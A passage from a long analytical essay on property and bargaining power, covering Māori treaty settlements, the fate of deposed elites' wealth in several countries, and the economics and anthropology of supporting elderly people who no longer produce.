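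The historian Aroha Harris told Te Ao Māori News that the process was "designed for the wholesale transfer of Māori land". Some politicians openly said they wanted to break up tribal ownership. As with the nawab of Bengal, this was forced renegotiation, here on a very large scale, because each transaction had a signature and a price. By 1920, according to Tupu.nz, Māori owned about 8 per cent of New Zealand.

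### "The sole arbiter of its own justice"

In 1848 the Ngāti Toa tribe gave land near Wellington to the Anglican Church for a school, which the Church never built. Wi Parata, a chief and former member of parliament, sued to get the land back. In *Wi Parata v. Bishop of Wellington* (1877), Chief Justice James Prendergast held that the treaty, as a transfer of sovereignty, was "a simple nullity", because Māori had no political body capable of ceding sovereignty. He also held that the courts could not question how the Crown dealt with Māori land rights, and that the Crown "must be the sole arbiter of its own justice". The US Supreme Court, by contrast, had ruled in favour of the Cherokee in 1832.

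The Privy Council in London, the empire's highest court of appeal, rejected part of this reasoning in 1901. New Zealand's parliament responded with laws that barred Māori from using customary title against the Crown. In 1941 the Privy Council held that the treaty had no force in the courts unless Parliament had written it into an act.

Māori leaders also appealed directly to the British government. Tāwhiao, the second Māori king, travelled to London in 1884 to ask the Queen to honour the treaty, and ministers referred him back to the New Zealand government. Britain had signed the treaty but was no longer willing to act as an outside protector, much as it later declined to help the Nizam of Hyderabad.

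### Why redress came after a century

Māori protested against the loss of their land throughout this period, so protest alone can't explain why governments began to listen in the 1970s. One difference was that Māori were no longer as weak. They now make up about 17.5 per cent of the population, three times their share in 1901, and about a third of the country's children, according to The Straits Times' *New Maori generation seeks to reshape New Zealand’s political landscape*. They had also moved to the cities, where other New Zealanders find protests harder to ignore. Around 90 per cent lived on or near their tribal land before the Second World War, and more than 80 per cent live in cities today.

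In 1975 thousands of people led by Whina Cooper, then 79, marched the length of the North Island to Parliament under the slogan "not one more acre". They arrived in October, and that month Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal. It could only recommend remedies, and only for what the Crown did from then on. In 1977 protesters occupied Bastion Point in Auckland, where the government planned to sell former tribal land for housing. They stayed for 506 days, until police and soldiers removed them.

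Matiu Rata, the minister who had steered the law creating the Tribunal through Parliament, left the Labour Party in 1979 and started a Māori party, which took votes from Labour in the four seats reserved for Māori. In 1985, after returning to power, Labour extended the Tribunal's jurisdiction back to 1840. This probably seemed a small concession, because governments could still ignore the Tribunal's recommendations.

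In 1986 the New Zealand government planned to transfer roughly 10 million hectares of Crown land to new state-owned companies, which might later sell it. Parliament had added a section to the act governing the transfers that forbade the Crown to act inconsistently with "the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi", but did not define them. The New Zealand Māori Council sued, and in the Lands case of 1987 all five judges of the Court of Appeal agreed that the treaty had created something like a partnership, in which both sides owed each other "the utmost good faith". They also agreed that the transfers could not go ahead without protection for Māori claims.

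The ruling gave Māori something to withhold, as the Cree had been able to withhold beaver pelts. Investors would pay less for land and companies that a court might tie up, so the government had a commercial reason to settle. The same thing happened at sea. Māori obtained court orders that held up a new system of tradable fishing quotas, and in 1992 the government settled their fishing claims by, among other things, paying $150 million towards half of Sealord, the country's largest fishing company. (Amounts from here on are in New Zealand dollars.)

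The courts could do this only because Parliament had written the treaty into an act, and Parliament could change the law. In 2003 the Court of Appeal ruled that Māori could seek customary title to the foreshore and seabed. The next year, despite a large march on Parliament, the Labour government passed a law that put both in Crown ownership. Tariana Turia, a Labour minister, resigned and helped found the Māori Party, which won four Māori seats in 2005. After 2008 it supported a National government, which repealed the law in 2011. Māori voting power was therefore enough to undo the breach within seven years, though the replacement law still made title hard to win.

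Changing attitudes must have mattered as well. Many Pākehā (New Zealanders of European descent) had been taught little about the confiscations at school and learned about them from the Tribunal's reports. But goodwill, votes, court orders and the sale of state assets all came within about fifteen years, and one country's history can't show which of them was indispensable. The timing suggests that the court orders did the most to turn public sympathy into financial redress.

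### From a claim to a settlement

Any Māori can bring a claim to the Tribunal that an act or omission of the Crown has harmed them and breached the principles of the treaty. For events before September 1992, they had to file by 1 September 2008. The Tribunal usually groups the historical claims from one district, commissions research, and hears witnesses, often at a marae, a tribe's meeting place. It then reports whether the Crown breached the treaty and recommends how to remedy any breach.

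The money comes from a separate negotiation with the government, and some tribes go straight to that stage. A tribe's negotiators first have to show that their people support them. The two sides sign an agreement in principle and then a detailed deed, which the tribe's members vote on before Parliament passes it into law. A typical settlement includes an agreed historical account, an apology, the return of some important places, and cash or Crown land. In return, the tribe gives up its historical claims, and neither the courts nor the Tribunal can reopen them.

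The Tribunal has one stronger power, which came out of the Lands case. It can order the Crown to return certain state forests and former Crown land transferred to state enterprises, even if a private buyer now owns the land. It has hardly ever used this power, but claimants can cite it in negotiations. Since 1993 the Tribunal has been unable to recommend the return of other private land. New Zealand has therefore avoided disturbing ordinary landowners, as American courts have tended to do, and taxpayers pay for redress instead.

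### Waikato-Tainui

In the 1860s the colonial government confiscated about 1.2 million acres from the Waikato tribes. An official inquiry in the 1920s found the confiscation excessive, and in 1946 the government agreed to pay the tribes £6,000 a year for fifty years and £5,000 a year after that, without adjusting for inflation.

In 1987 their negotiator, Robert Mahuta, lodged a claim. Two years later the Court of Appeal stopped the government from selling the state coal company's land in the Waikato until it protected the claim. The tribes chose to negotiate instead of waiting for a full hearing. In May 1995 they accepted $170 million in land and cash, along with an apology for the invasion. Queen Elizabeth II signed the settlement act in person later that year.

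An often-quoted estimate puts Waikato-Tainui's losses at about $12 billion, so their $170 million settlement came to 1.4 per cent of what they had lost. In December 1994 the government had announced that all historical settlements together would cost no more than $1 billion. Māori meetings around the country rejected this limit, but Waikato-Tainui negotiated on the basis that it might hold, and asked for protection in case it didn't. Their settlement was 17 per cent of the $1 billion, so if the total ever passed that figure, measured in 1994 dollars, the Crown would owe them 17 per cent of the excess. At a total of $1.6 billion, they would receive another $102 million.

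Ngāi Tahu's $170 million settlement, which became law in 1998, included a similar clause. The government dropped the limit, the total passed $1 billion, and in 2012 Waikato-Tainui received a first top-up of about $70 million. More payments followed, after arguments about what should count towards the total. The clause has worked much better than the Crown's promise to raise the Robinson annuities in Canada, probably because it relies on a formula instead of an official's judgement.

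The tribe nearly lost the money around 2000 after investments that included a stake in a professional rugby league club. It recovered mainly through property, including a large shopping centre on a former air force base that the Crown had returned. By the early 2020s its assets were worth around $2 billion. That figure includes the top-ups and doesn't subtract debts, so it isn't a return on the original $170 million.

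Settlements across all tribes had reached about $2.7 billion by the mid-2020s, roughly what New Zealand spends on state pensions every seven weeks. They are usually estimated to cover 1 to 2 per cent of the value of what Māori lost, which would put the losses between $135 billion and $270 billion, though nobody has valued them carefully. Governments defend the low share on the grounds that present-day taxpayers didn't take the land and that full compensation would be unaffordable, and many Māori say they accepted it because the only alternative was more years of waiting. The settlements have given tribes capital and a voice in local decisions, but Māori unemployment is still 10.9 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent nationally.

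### The Treaty Principles Bill

A coalition led by the centre-right National Party, with the libertarian ACT and the populist New Zealand First, took office in November 2023. ACT's leader, David Seymour, wanted Parliament to define the treaty's principles and then put the definition to a referendum. His bill set out three principles: Parliament has full power to make laws; the Crown will respect the rights Māori had when they signed the treaty, but will respect any that differ from everyone else's only if a treaty settlement records them; and everyone is equal before the law.

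Seymour pointed out that Parliament had been putting "principles" into acts since 1975 without defining them, leaving judges, officials and the Tribunal to do so without voters having a say. In his view, the result gave people different rights according to their ancestry. His opponents thought one party to an agreement was proposing to rewrite it without the other's consent and to let the majority vote on a minority's rights. They added that Seymour's second principle left almost nothing of tino rangatiratanga outside existing settlements. Seymour was right about who had defined the principles, but his own definition had little basis in article 2 of either text.

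National agreed to support the bill only at its first reading, on 14 November 2024. According to etos.media's *Neuseeland*, the 22-year-old Māori Party member Hana-Rāwhiti Maipi-Clarke interrupted the sitting by tearing up a copy of the bill and beginning a haka. Days later, police counted about 42,000 people in a march to Parliament. About 90 per cent of the roughly 300,000 submissions to the committee studying the bill opposed it. Parliament rejected the bill in April 2025 by 112 votes to 11, with only ACT in favour.

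### Treaty duties in other laws

The government also made smaller changes that have been harder to stop. In 2025 it tightened the test for customary title to the foreshore. That November it removed school boards' legal duty to give effect to the treaty, through a late addition to a bill. In October 2026 the Tribunal found that this had "blindsided Māori" and recommended an apology and the return of the duty, according to RNZ's *Schools Treaty decision blindsided Māori and Crown should apologise, Waitangi Tribunal says* (2026). Education minister Erica Stanford replied that treaty obligations belong to the Crown, not to school boards, and that the best way to meet them was to improve Māori pupils' results.

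In September 2026 the government introduced three bills on references to the treaty in other laws (Te Ao Māori News, *Te Pāti Māori condemns the Government’s three Treaty bills*, 2026). One would repeal some references to the treaty's principles, and another would standardise wording without changing its legal effect. The third would replace phrases such as "give effect to" and "honour" with "take into account". Paul Goldsmith, the justice minister, said that this would make the law more consistent without weakening it. That is hard to accept for any act that now says "give effect to", because an official can take something into account and then decide against it. The Tribunal had recommended in July that the Crown pause the reforms (Tukaki, *Waitangi Tribunal Calls for Immediate Halt to Treaty Clause Reforms*, 2026). All three bills passed their first readings on 19 September and went to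 a committee.

The election on 7 November left the outcome open. The final count gave the governing parties 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority, and they can stay in power only with Opportunity, a new centrist party that won seven (AP's *Deadlocked Final Result In New Zealand's Election* (2026) has the figures). On the Tribunal, the four parties that would have to agree are far apart. Te Ao Māori News' *Where the parties stand on Māori policy as post-election talks loom* (2026) lists what each campaigned for:

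| Party | Policy |
|---|---|
| National | No specific Māori policy |
| ACT | Limit the Tribunal to historical claims, then close it |
| New Zealand First | Abolish the Tribunal within 100 days, with a commission to finish the historical claims, and hold a referendum on the Māori seats |
| Opportunity | Honour existing settlements, undo the 2025 change on the foreshore and give the treaty more weight in lawmaking |

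Labour, the Greens and the Māori Party wanted to restore or strengthen treaty duties, and the last two would make the Tribunal's recommendations binding.

On 1 December Te Ao Māori News' *Iwi chairs urge NZ First to open talks with Labour* (2026) reported an open letter from a forum of 94 tribal bodies. By the forum's own count, the government had "erased" 170 laws and policies affecting Māori in three years. The forum also warned that another coalition with ACT could undermine the settlements, though none of the four parties has proposed taking back settlement money or land. A tribe that owns a shopping centre is probably much safer than one that relies on a phrase in an education act, because Parliament can delete the phrase by a simple majority without paying compensation. The new Parliament has to meet by 14 January 2027. Unfinished bills from the last Parliament lapse unless the new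 one votes to revive them, so the three treaty bills may depend on what Opportunity accepts in return for its seven votes.

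## Former ruling classes whose property outlasted their power, or did not

A Māori tribe's shopping centre is hard to take partly because the tribe holds it under the same law as every other shopping centre in New Zealand. A new ruling group may likewise spare the property of the group it replaced because its own wealth depends on the same rules. If so, fallen elites should have kept their wealth where their successors were the same kind of owners and lost it elsewhere, but the historical record only partly fits this pattern.

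### German princes and Japanese samurai

When the larger German states absorbed the smaller ones between 1803 and 1806, bishops who had ruled territories received pensions for life, but the Church lost most of its land in those territories. Much of it went to secular princes whose own territories France had annexed. Secular princes and counts who lost their states in 1806 kept their estates as private property, along with many feudal dues, under Napoleon's treaty with his German allies. The German states renewed this guarantee in 1815. Some of these families, such as the Fürstenbergs, still own large forests.

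This fits the theory, because the kings of Bavaria and Württemberg had inherited their lands, as the counts had, while bishops did not inherit theirs. But Napoleon's backing also helped the counts.

In 1926, after the German monarchies had fallen, a referendum tested the theory. Communists and Social Democrats had forced the vote on whether to take the former ruling families' property without compensation, and opponents warned that small owners would be next. About 14.5 million people voted for the measure, millions more than had voted for the two parties at the previous election, but it failed because it needed about 20 million, half of all registered voters. After 1945, the authorities in the Soviet zone, who had no stake in private land, seized every estate over 100 hectares without compensation.

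Samurai from a few domains, the territories of Japan's lords, overthrew the shogun's government in 1868. They abolished the domains in 1871 and then their own class's hereditary stipends, although *The Importance of Entrepreneurship in Japan’s Late Nineteenth Century Meiji Industrial Transformation* notes that they might have been expected to protect their class. By 1873 the stipends took up to half of state revenues, according to Samurai Archives, a reference wiki. The government let samurai convert their stipends into government bonds in 1873 and made conversion compulsory from 1876. The 1876 bond issue came to 174 million yen, nearly a third of national income.

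Holders of larger stipends received bonds that were worth fewer years of their stipend and paid lower interest. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Former stipend (yen a year) | Bonds received, in years of stipend | Interest | Share of yearly income kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 5 to 7.5 | 5% | 25% to 38% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 7.75 to 11 | 6% | 47% to 66% |
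| Under 100 | 11.5 to 14 | 7% | 81% to 98% |

The scale favoured poorer samurai, but they had little to begin with. About 260,000 people received the 7 per cent bonds, worth an average of about 415 yen per person. The interest came to 29 yen a year, less than a labourer earned. The 500 or so people in the top group, mostly former lords, received about 60,000 yen each. Many lords put their bonds into a bank of their own, which in 1877 lent the government 15 million yen to crush a samurai rebellion. The government also printed money for the war, and the price of rice roughly doubled by 1880. Most stipends had been set in rice until 1875, so the switch to fixed yen payments cost the samurai much more than the table suggests.

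*Making reform and stability compatible with each other* explains why so few of the old elite resisted. The revolution had taken away their bargaining power, and the new government gave posts to those with financial or administrative skills, who could otherwise have led an opposition. Others accepted the change as long as they expected to be treated better than others who had lost out.

The new leaders drew salaries and no longer needed stipends, but they needed people to trust government debt, and they kept paying interest on the bonds. Shared rules seem to have protected only the kinds of property that the leaders still relied on.

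### Britain's landed families

Britain's aristocracy gradually lost its political power to elected governments, without any seizure of its land. From 1911, the House of Lords could only delay most laws.

British hereditary peers stayed rich, but much less so than before. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* describes a study of the estates left by hereditary peers who died between 1858 and 2018. Their mean wealth, in today's money, fell from over £20 million in the early twentieth century to about £5 million. Average real incomes in Britain rose about fivefold over roughly the same period, so a peer's fortune fell by about three quarters in purchasing power and by about 95 per cent relative to an average income.

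*A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton 2024) finds that the decline began only after the First World War and was not linked to farmland prices. Peers' wealth fell along with that of the rich in general. The richest 1 per cent of people in England held roughly 70 per cent of personal wealth before 1914 and about 20 per cent by the 1980s.

British voters who would never have supported seizing a duke's estate did support taxing it when he died, and the top rate of inheritance tax reached 80 per cent after the Second World War. Peers' wealth probably fell less than the records show, since Bond and Morton give tax avoidance a large role, and wealth that a peer passed on early or placed in a trust may be missing. Even so, peers fared worse in relative terms than a group that keeps its holdings while others grow richer.

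### Constitutions written by departing rulers

Some ruling groups write protection for themselves into law before they leave power. In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo report that over two thirds of the countries that became democracies after the Second World War did so under constitutions inherited from the outgoing regime. These democracies redistribute less than others, and their former rulers are less likely to end up in prison or exile. Some later rewrite their constitutions, often after the old leaders have died or lost influence. A ruling group strong enough to dictate a constitution may also be strong enough to protect itself without one, so these outcomes may be due to the group's existing power rather than the constitution.

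Zimbabwe and South Africa both came under majority rule through negotiated constitutions that protected white landowners, but in Zimbabwe the protection was fixed for only ten years. Under the settlement reached in London in 1979, the government could take only under-used farmland for resettlement, and it had to pay the full price. At the time of the settlement, about 6,000 white farmers held roughly two fifths of the country.

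The mass seizures began in 2000, ten years after the protection expired. That February the government lost a referendum on a new constitution that would have let it take farms without paying for the land, and it faced a new opposition party that many white farmers supported. Veterans of the independence war then led occupations of the farms, with the government's backing. A few hundred of about 4,500 white farmers remained by the end of the decade. A 2005 constitutional amendment stopped owners from challenging the seizures in court.

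Zimbabwe's tobacco crop fell from 237 million kilograms in 2000 to 49 million in 2008. By 2023 it had recovered to nearly 300 million, grown largely by smallholders. The farm seizures coincided with reckless money printing and droughts, so the seizures can't explain all of the economic collapse.

In 2020 Zimbabwe's government agreed to pay former farm owners US$3.5 billion for buildings, irrigation and other improvements, but nothing for the land itself. The first payments, in 2025, totalled $3.1 million in cash, 1 per cent of what the state owed the owners of 378 farms. The rest was to come in government bonds. By then the government was also offering the new occupants title deeds they could sell or borrow against, but banks are less willing to lend against such deeds while the old owners' claims are unsettled.

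The property clause in South Africa's 1996 constitution has no expiry date. The state may expropriate land in the public interest, including for land reform, but must pay "just and equitable" compensation, which depends on market value and other factors such as how the owner acquired the land. In 2017 a government audit found that white people, then about 8 per cent of the population, owned 72 per cent of the farmland held by individuals.

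Some leaders of the governing party, the African National Congress (ANC), have a personal interest in the same rules. Cyril Ramaphosa, its chief negotiator in the 1990s, made a fortune in business before he became president. But he and most of the others became rich after accepting the property clause, so their wealth may help explain why the clause has lasted, but not why the ANC agreed to it. When it agreed, the outgoing government still controlled the army, and white owners ran most of the large companies.

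In December 2021 a constitutional amendment allowing expropriation without compensation won 204 votes in South Africa's parliament, 63 short of the two thirds it needed. President Ramaphosa signed an ordinary law, the Expropriation Act, in January 2025. It allows the state to pay nothing where that would be just and equitable, for example for abandoned land or land held only until its price rises. Owners can still go to court, so the law is much narrower than Zimbabwe's land seizures.

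### Seizures without consent

In France, revolutionary governments took the Church's land from 1789 and, from 1792, the land of the émigrés, the nobles and others who had fled abroad. The governments sold this land to hundreds of thousands of buyers. When the monarchy returned in 1814, it gave back only what was still unsold. It confirmed the buyers' titles to the rest because annulling so many sales could have started another revolution.

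The émigrés received compensation in 1825, after one of them became king as Charles X. They were given 3 per cent bonds with a face value of almost a billion francs, which were worth about 600 million if investors wanted a 5 per cent return. The compensation also benefited buyers of the confiscated land, because doubts about their titles had kept its price below that of other land. The new owners in France and Zimbabwe had gained from a breach of the old rules, but they then wanted secure titles, which gave both governments a reason to compensate the previous owners.

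The Bolsheviks took power in Russia in November 1917 and seized property from more than one class. They began with the estates of the nobility and the Church, most of which the peasants divided among themselves. In January 1918 they nationalised the banks, expecting to find wealth they could use at once, but found little. They repudiated foreign debts, including $4.5 billion that Russia had borrowed during the war. They nationalised large factories in June, and by then armed brigades were taking grain from the peasants who had just acquired the landlords' fields. By November 1920 they had nationalised even workshops with one or two workers. People later called this system War Communism.

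The figures below come from Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia’s Home Front, 1914-1922*, and use the Soviet Union's later borders throughout.

| Year | Farm output | Large-scale industry | National income per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1917 | 80 | 73 | 77 |
| 1918 | 61 | 31 | 47 |
| 1919 | 53 | 17 | 41 |
| 1921 | 45 | 16 | 37 |
| 1922 | 54 | 22 | 43 |

Russian income per head fell by 39 per cent in 1918 alone, before the heaviest fighting between the Red and White armies. *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison, 2011) found that Russia had come through the First World War somewhat better than historians had thought, so more of the collapse happened after 1917. More than five million people may have died of hunger and disease around 1921.

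Farming offers a rough way to separate the effects of confiscation from those of civil war. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants sowed 20 per cent less land in provinces where there was fighting and 12 per cent less in provinces where there was none. If the provinces were otherwise alike, about three fifths of the fall in the war zones would have happened without the fighting. Rye yields in 1918 and 1919 show a similar pattern, falling more than 30 per cent where there was fighting and more than 20 per cent where there was none.

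Three fifths is probably too high an estimate of the effect of confiscation. Peaceful provinces had also lost men and horses to the army, and towns no longer made the goods that peasants wanted to buy. The historian Lars Lih points out that peasants with nothing to buy had little reason to grow a surplus even before the state demanded it. In 1918 Germany also occupied Ukraine, which had grown two fifths of Russia's grain.

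Harrison and Markevich think confiscation and rule by decree were probably the first cause of the economic collapse, but say the question still needs a definitive study. Their stronger evidence is that the economy did not recover when the fighting stopped. The government kept taking grain until March 1921, when uprisings by sailors and peasants forced it to stop. Peasants kept farming without the landlords, and the seizure of their own harvests probably did far more damage than the loss of the landlords.

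China's Communists also took land from landlords and then from the peasants who had received it. By 1952 they had given land to about 300 million people, often after public trials of landlords. Estimates of the number killed range from several hundred thousand to more than two million. By the end of 1956 nearly all farming households belonged to collectives, and many of the new owners had therefore held their land for less than five years.

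### Land reform in Japan and Taiwan

Japan and Taiwan also took land from landlords after the Second World War, but let the new owners keep it. In Japan, then under American occupation, the government bought all the land of absentee landlords and nearly all the land that resident landlords rented out beyond about one hectare. It resold nearly 2 million hectares, mostly to the tenants who farmed them, and the share of farmland worked by tenants fell from 46 per cent to about 10.

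Japan's postwar land reform came close to confiscating landlords' land. The government based its purchase prices on the 1945 price of rice but bought most of the land in 1947 and 1948, when wholesale prices were about 14 and 37 times their 1945 level, respectively. By that measure, landlords received between 3 and 7 per cent of the official price's original value. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that this was just compensation. In 1965, when former landlords had influence in the governing party, parliament voted them a further payment of about 150 billion yen.

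Taiwan paid its landlords more. In 1949 the Nationalist government, which fled there after losing the civil war in China, capped rents at 37.5 per cent of the main crop. In 1953 it made landlords sell whatever they rented out above about three hectares of average paddy field, at 2.5 times the yearly harvest. This price equalled 6.7 years of capped rent, about a third of the value of a permanent rent at 5 per cent interest. Landlords received 70 per cent of it in bonds payable in crops, which protected them from inflation, and the rest in shares of four state companies. Many sold their shares cheaply, but a few families used theirs to become industrialists.

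Neither seizure deterred investment in the economy as a whole. Japan grew by nearly 10 per cent a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, and Taiwan grew almost as fast. Land reform may not have caused much of this growth. The economists Oliver Kim and Jen-Kuan Wang found that breaking up Taiwan's estates in 1953 did little to raise rice yields. Both countries also had American aid and military protection.

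A factory owner deciding whether to invest has to guess how likely he is to be the next to lose his property. In the earlier example, an improvement costs 10 and brings in 1 a year, with a discount factor of 0.95, so it is worth making only if the owner puts the risk of losing it below about 4 per cent a year. Owners in Russia in 1918 could hardly have thought the risk that low. Factory owners in Taiwan apparently did, although the government had just taken land from about 100,000 landlords.

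Three things probably reassured other owners. The laws in both countries set a size limit, so anyone could see who was affected. Farming continued because most landlords had only collected rent, whereas Zimbabwe's white farmers had run their farms themselves. And the former tenants became owners with a reason to oppose further seizures. But in Japan the occupiers also broke up the holding companies of the great business families and taxed the largest fortunes at up to 90 per cent. They left the factories in private hands, which may have been enough to reassure owners.

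The land reforms in Japan and Taiwan therefore weaken the idea that owners will protect one another because each fears being next. This fear helped Germany's former princes in 1926, but other owners have no reason to defend a group that the government can convincingly single out. India's princes were equally easy to single out when Parliament abolished their privy purses in 1971.

In each of the contained seizures, the new rulers had little personal stake in what they took. Taiwan's Nationalists had left their own land on the mainland, and the Americans who directed Japan's reform owned no land there. Reform had stalled on the mainland, where landlords dominated the Nationalist government for decades, and it would probably have stalled in Taiwan and Japan under a similar government.

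### What the children and grandchildren recovered

Losing property does not always end a family's advantage. The clearest evidence comes from the American South, where abolition ended slaveholders' legal claim to own other people and, almost at once, erased about half of white Southern wealth. Slaveholding was a far greater wrong than any breach of a property rule, and the families it had enriched did not compensate the people they had enslaved. Britain had granted its slaveholders £20 million in 1833, when many of them or their allies sat in Parliament, but the defeated Southern slaveholders received nothing, except in Washington, D.C.

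*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019, working paper) links about 200,000 white Southern household heads from the 1860 census to the 1870 census, and 350,000 of their sons to the 1900 census. It compares families that were equally rich in 1860 but whose surnames were more or less common among slaveholders in their county. Among the richer families, those with slaveholding surnames were up to 15 per cent poorer than the others by 1870. Surnames only roughly indicate who owned slaves, and after adjusting for this the loss was about 38 per cent.

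By 1900 the sons of the two groups were about equally well off. Grandsons from likely slaveholding families were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely than the others to have attended high school. The published version, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), makes the slightly more cautious claims that the sons "almost entirely recovered" and the grandsons caught up completely.

The 1900 census did not record wealth, so the study estimates it from each son's occupation and place of residence. A struggling planter and a prosperous one in the same county would get the same estimate, which could hide part of a remaining gap. Slaveholders' families also recovered only relative to other white Southerners, in a region that had become much poorer than the North. By 1870 even families unlikely to have owned slaves held at least 50 per cent less wealth than Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860,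 and about a quarter of the South's loss passed to the sons.

Ager and colleagues think connections mattered most to slaveholding families' recovery. Sons of slaveholders tended to marry into other slaveholding families, often ones that had lost less, and relatives helped them into trade and manufacturing. But the families also had land to rebuild on. Most white Southerners had kept theirs because proposals to divide the largest estates among freed people had failed by 1866. Southern legislatures soon passed laws that restricted Black workers' freedom to change employers.

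Chinese landlords kept neither land nor connections of that kind, and for decades the state held their class background against their children. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (2020), by Alberto Alesina and colleagues, found that the revolution largely removed the gap in income and schooling between the children of the pre-revolutionary elite and their peers, but that the elite's grandchildren earn about 16 per cent more a year than other people of their generation. The grandchildren also have more schooling and, in surveys, value effort more. The study uses land reform records, censuses and a recent household survey that asks about the class label officials gave a family in the 1950s. It attributes much of the recovery to what parents taught their children.

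The survey misses families that died out or fled to Taiwan or Hong Kong, so the 16 per cent figure applies to the descendants of people who survived and stayed in China, not to the class as a whole.

The same problem may affect *People versus Places* (Shiue and Keller, 2025), a study of an earlier collapse, the fall of the Ming dynasty in the mid-seventeenth century. VoxChina reports that it follows about 1,600 family lines over the next five generations. Descendants in the villages hit hardest were at first less likely than others to reach the elite, but by the third generation they were more likely to, even though the hardest-hit regions stayed worse off. The families seem to have turned to careers in the civil service, which chose its officials by examination. The Qing, who took over the empire after Chinese rebels had brought down the Ming, kept the examinations, so a family that had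 lost its land could still teach its sons the texts they needed to pass.

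## Support for old people who no longer produce

A fallen family could hope that its grandchildren would rise again, but an eighty-year-old who can no longer work has no similar recovery to hope for. Old people predictably lose bargaining power, often to their own children. Yet most societies feed many people who will never produce food again. They might do so for several reasons, each with different implications for who gets help and when it stops.

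| Reason for support | Who receives it | When it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Affection for kin | People with living relatives | When relatives die, leave or quarrel |
| Remaining usefulness | People who find food, mind children or know things others need | When they become helpless |
| Property they still control | People who can withhold it or take it back | When they give it away for good |
| The wish to be supported in turn | People who supported their own elders | When the young no longer expect the same |

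### Paying now to be supported later

Suppose an adult gives up c to support an old person, and receives b if he lives to be old himself, which happens with probability p. If the young refuse to support anyone who refused in his turn, a self-interested adult will pay as long as

δpb ≥ c.

With c = 10, b = 20 and δ = 0.9, the prospect of support is worth 10.8 at p = 0.6, which is more than c, so a self-interested producer supports the old. He doesn't at p = 0.5, because the prospect is then worth only 9. If the strong will never be weak, p is zero, and they have no selfish reason to support the weak, however large b is. That is why some writers on AI stress that AI systems will also become obsolete.

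A δ of 0.9 is high for a delay of decades between giving support and receiving it. The yearly δ of 0.95 in the earlier examples compounds to about 0.21 over thirty years. At p = 0.6, the adult would then want a b of 78 in return for his 10.

Samuelson (1958), in *An exact consumption-loan model of interest*, imagined people who work, then retire, and can't store anything. No worker will lend to a retired person, who will be dead before the loan is due. But everyone can gain if each generation supports the one before it. If each generation is a fifth larger than the last and everyone survives to retire, each person receives a fifth more than they gave.

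The arrangement is less favourable in a population of constant size. If each adult gives 10 and half of all adults reach old age, each survivor receives 20. If 60 per cent do, each receives 16.7. Either way, an adult can expect to get back 10 on average, but later, which is worth less than 10 now to anyone who is at all impatient. People will therefore support the old for purely selfish reasons only if the economy is growing or if food is worth more to someone who can't get any than to someone who can. The second condition is probably common.

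Samuelson suggested that money could support the old, with workers accepting tokens from them and spending the tokens in their own old age. The economics blog Moneyness (2012) objects that he never explains why workers would accept the tokens without knowing that the next generation will. Hammond's *Charity* (1975) offered an answer based on reputation, in which the young refuse support only to old people who refused it to others when they were young. Unlike merchants who join a boycott, the punisher loses nothing, since he keeps both the support he would have given and his good name.

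However, the young have to know how an old person behaved decades earlier, which they usually do in a village or a family. In one of the Grimms' tales, a couple make the husband's old father eat from a wooden bowl in the corner, until they find their small son carving a trough for them to eat from when he grows up.

Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, applied similar reasoning to organisations that outlive their members. He found that it can make sense to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks, because they have the most future benefits to lose by shirking, while a colleague about to retire has almost none. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved that such groups can sustain nearly any outcome that benefits all their members, if lives are long and overlap enough. Like the other folk theorems, this result shows which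 outcomes are possible but not which will occur.

### What small societies did

In an early large comparison, the sociologist Leo Simmons used reports on 71 societies in 1945. He thought that old people's security depended heavily on their property and on knowledge that others needed. In the early 1980s the anthropologists Anthony Glascock and Susan Feinman used a standard sample of 60 non-industrial societies and distinguished killing old people, abandoning them, and forsaking them, which meant withholding food, shelter or care. Glascock later found at least one of these practices in about half of the roughly forty societies with usable reports. *Poverty and Witch Killing* (Miguel 2005) puts the share at over a third in a group of such surveys and reports that food supplies often determined how societies treated their old.

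These figures count societies, so a few remembered killings can put a society on the list, and visitors are more likely to record an abandonment than everyday care. The figures therefore don't show how likely an old person was to be killed or abandoned. Glascock and Feinman's more useful finding is that the same society often supported old people who were still active and hastened the deaths of those who had become helpless. This fits the usefulness explanation, but a rise in c would produce the same pattern, because a band that often moves camp finds it far harder to carry someone than to feed someone who can walk.

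The Ache of eastern Paraguay lived by hunting and gathering until the 1970s and shared meat widely within the band. People who remembered that life told Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado, for *Ache Life History* (1996), that a younger man might kill a woman who had grown too old to keep up. The band expected old men to walk away and not come back. One man recalled killing old women he called aunts, so kinship did not always protect them. The Ache knew one another's histories well enough to support only those who had supported others, but they had settled on a different custom. That custom is also stable, because an adult who expects no support in old age has no selfish reason to support old people now.

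Most old foragers were not helpless, though. Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan estimated in 2007 that 64 per cent of hunter-gatherers who reached the age of 15 lived to 45, and that adults most often died at around 72. Among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, Kristen Hawkes and colleagues found that women past childbearing spent more time foraging than younger women. When a mother was nursing a new baby, her older children grew better if their grandmother foraged more. The Hadza samples were small, but other evidence supports the findings. In a 2020 study of about 1,800 hunters at 40 sites, skill peaked in the early thirties and then declined slowly. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, older people were the most highly regarded for storytelling and other skills that need little strength.

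Even a very selfish younger generation would therefore have had reason to support its elders for much of their old age. The last few years of the elders' lives are a better test of the other reasons for support.

### Witch killings after bad harvests

Miguel studied 67 villages in Meatu, a poor farming district in western Tanzania, from 1992 to 2002. His survey teams asked village councils which years had murders, droughts, floods or epidemics. The councils reported 65 killings of supposed witches and 68 other murders. He has details of 53 of the supposed witches, the most recent victim in each village. Of these, 96 per cent were women, their average age was 58, and 87 per cent lived with other people. The killers were typically relatives.

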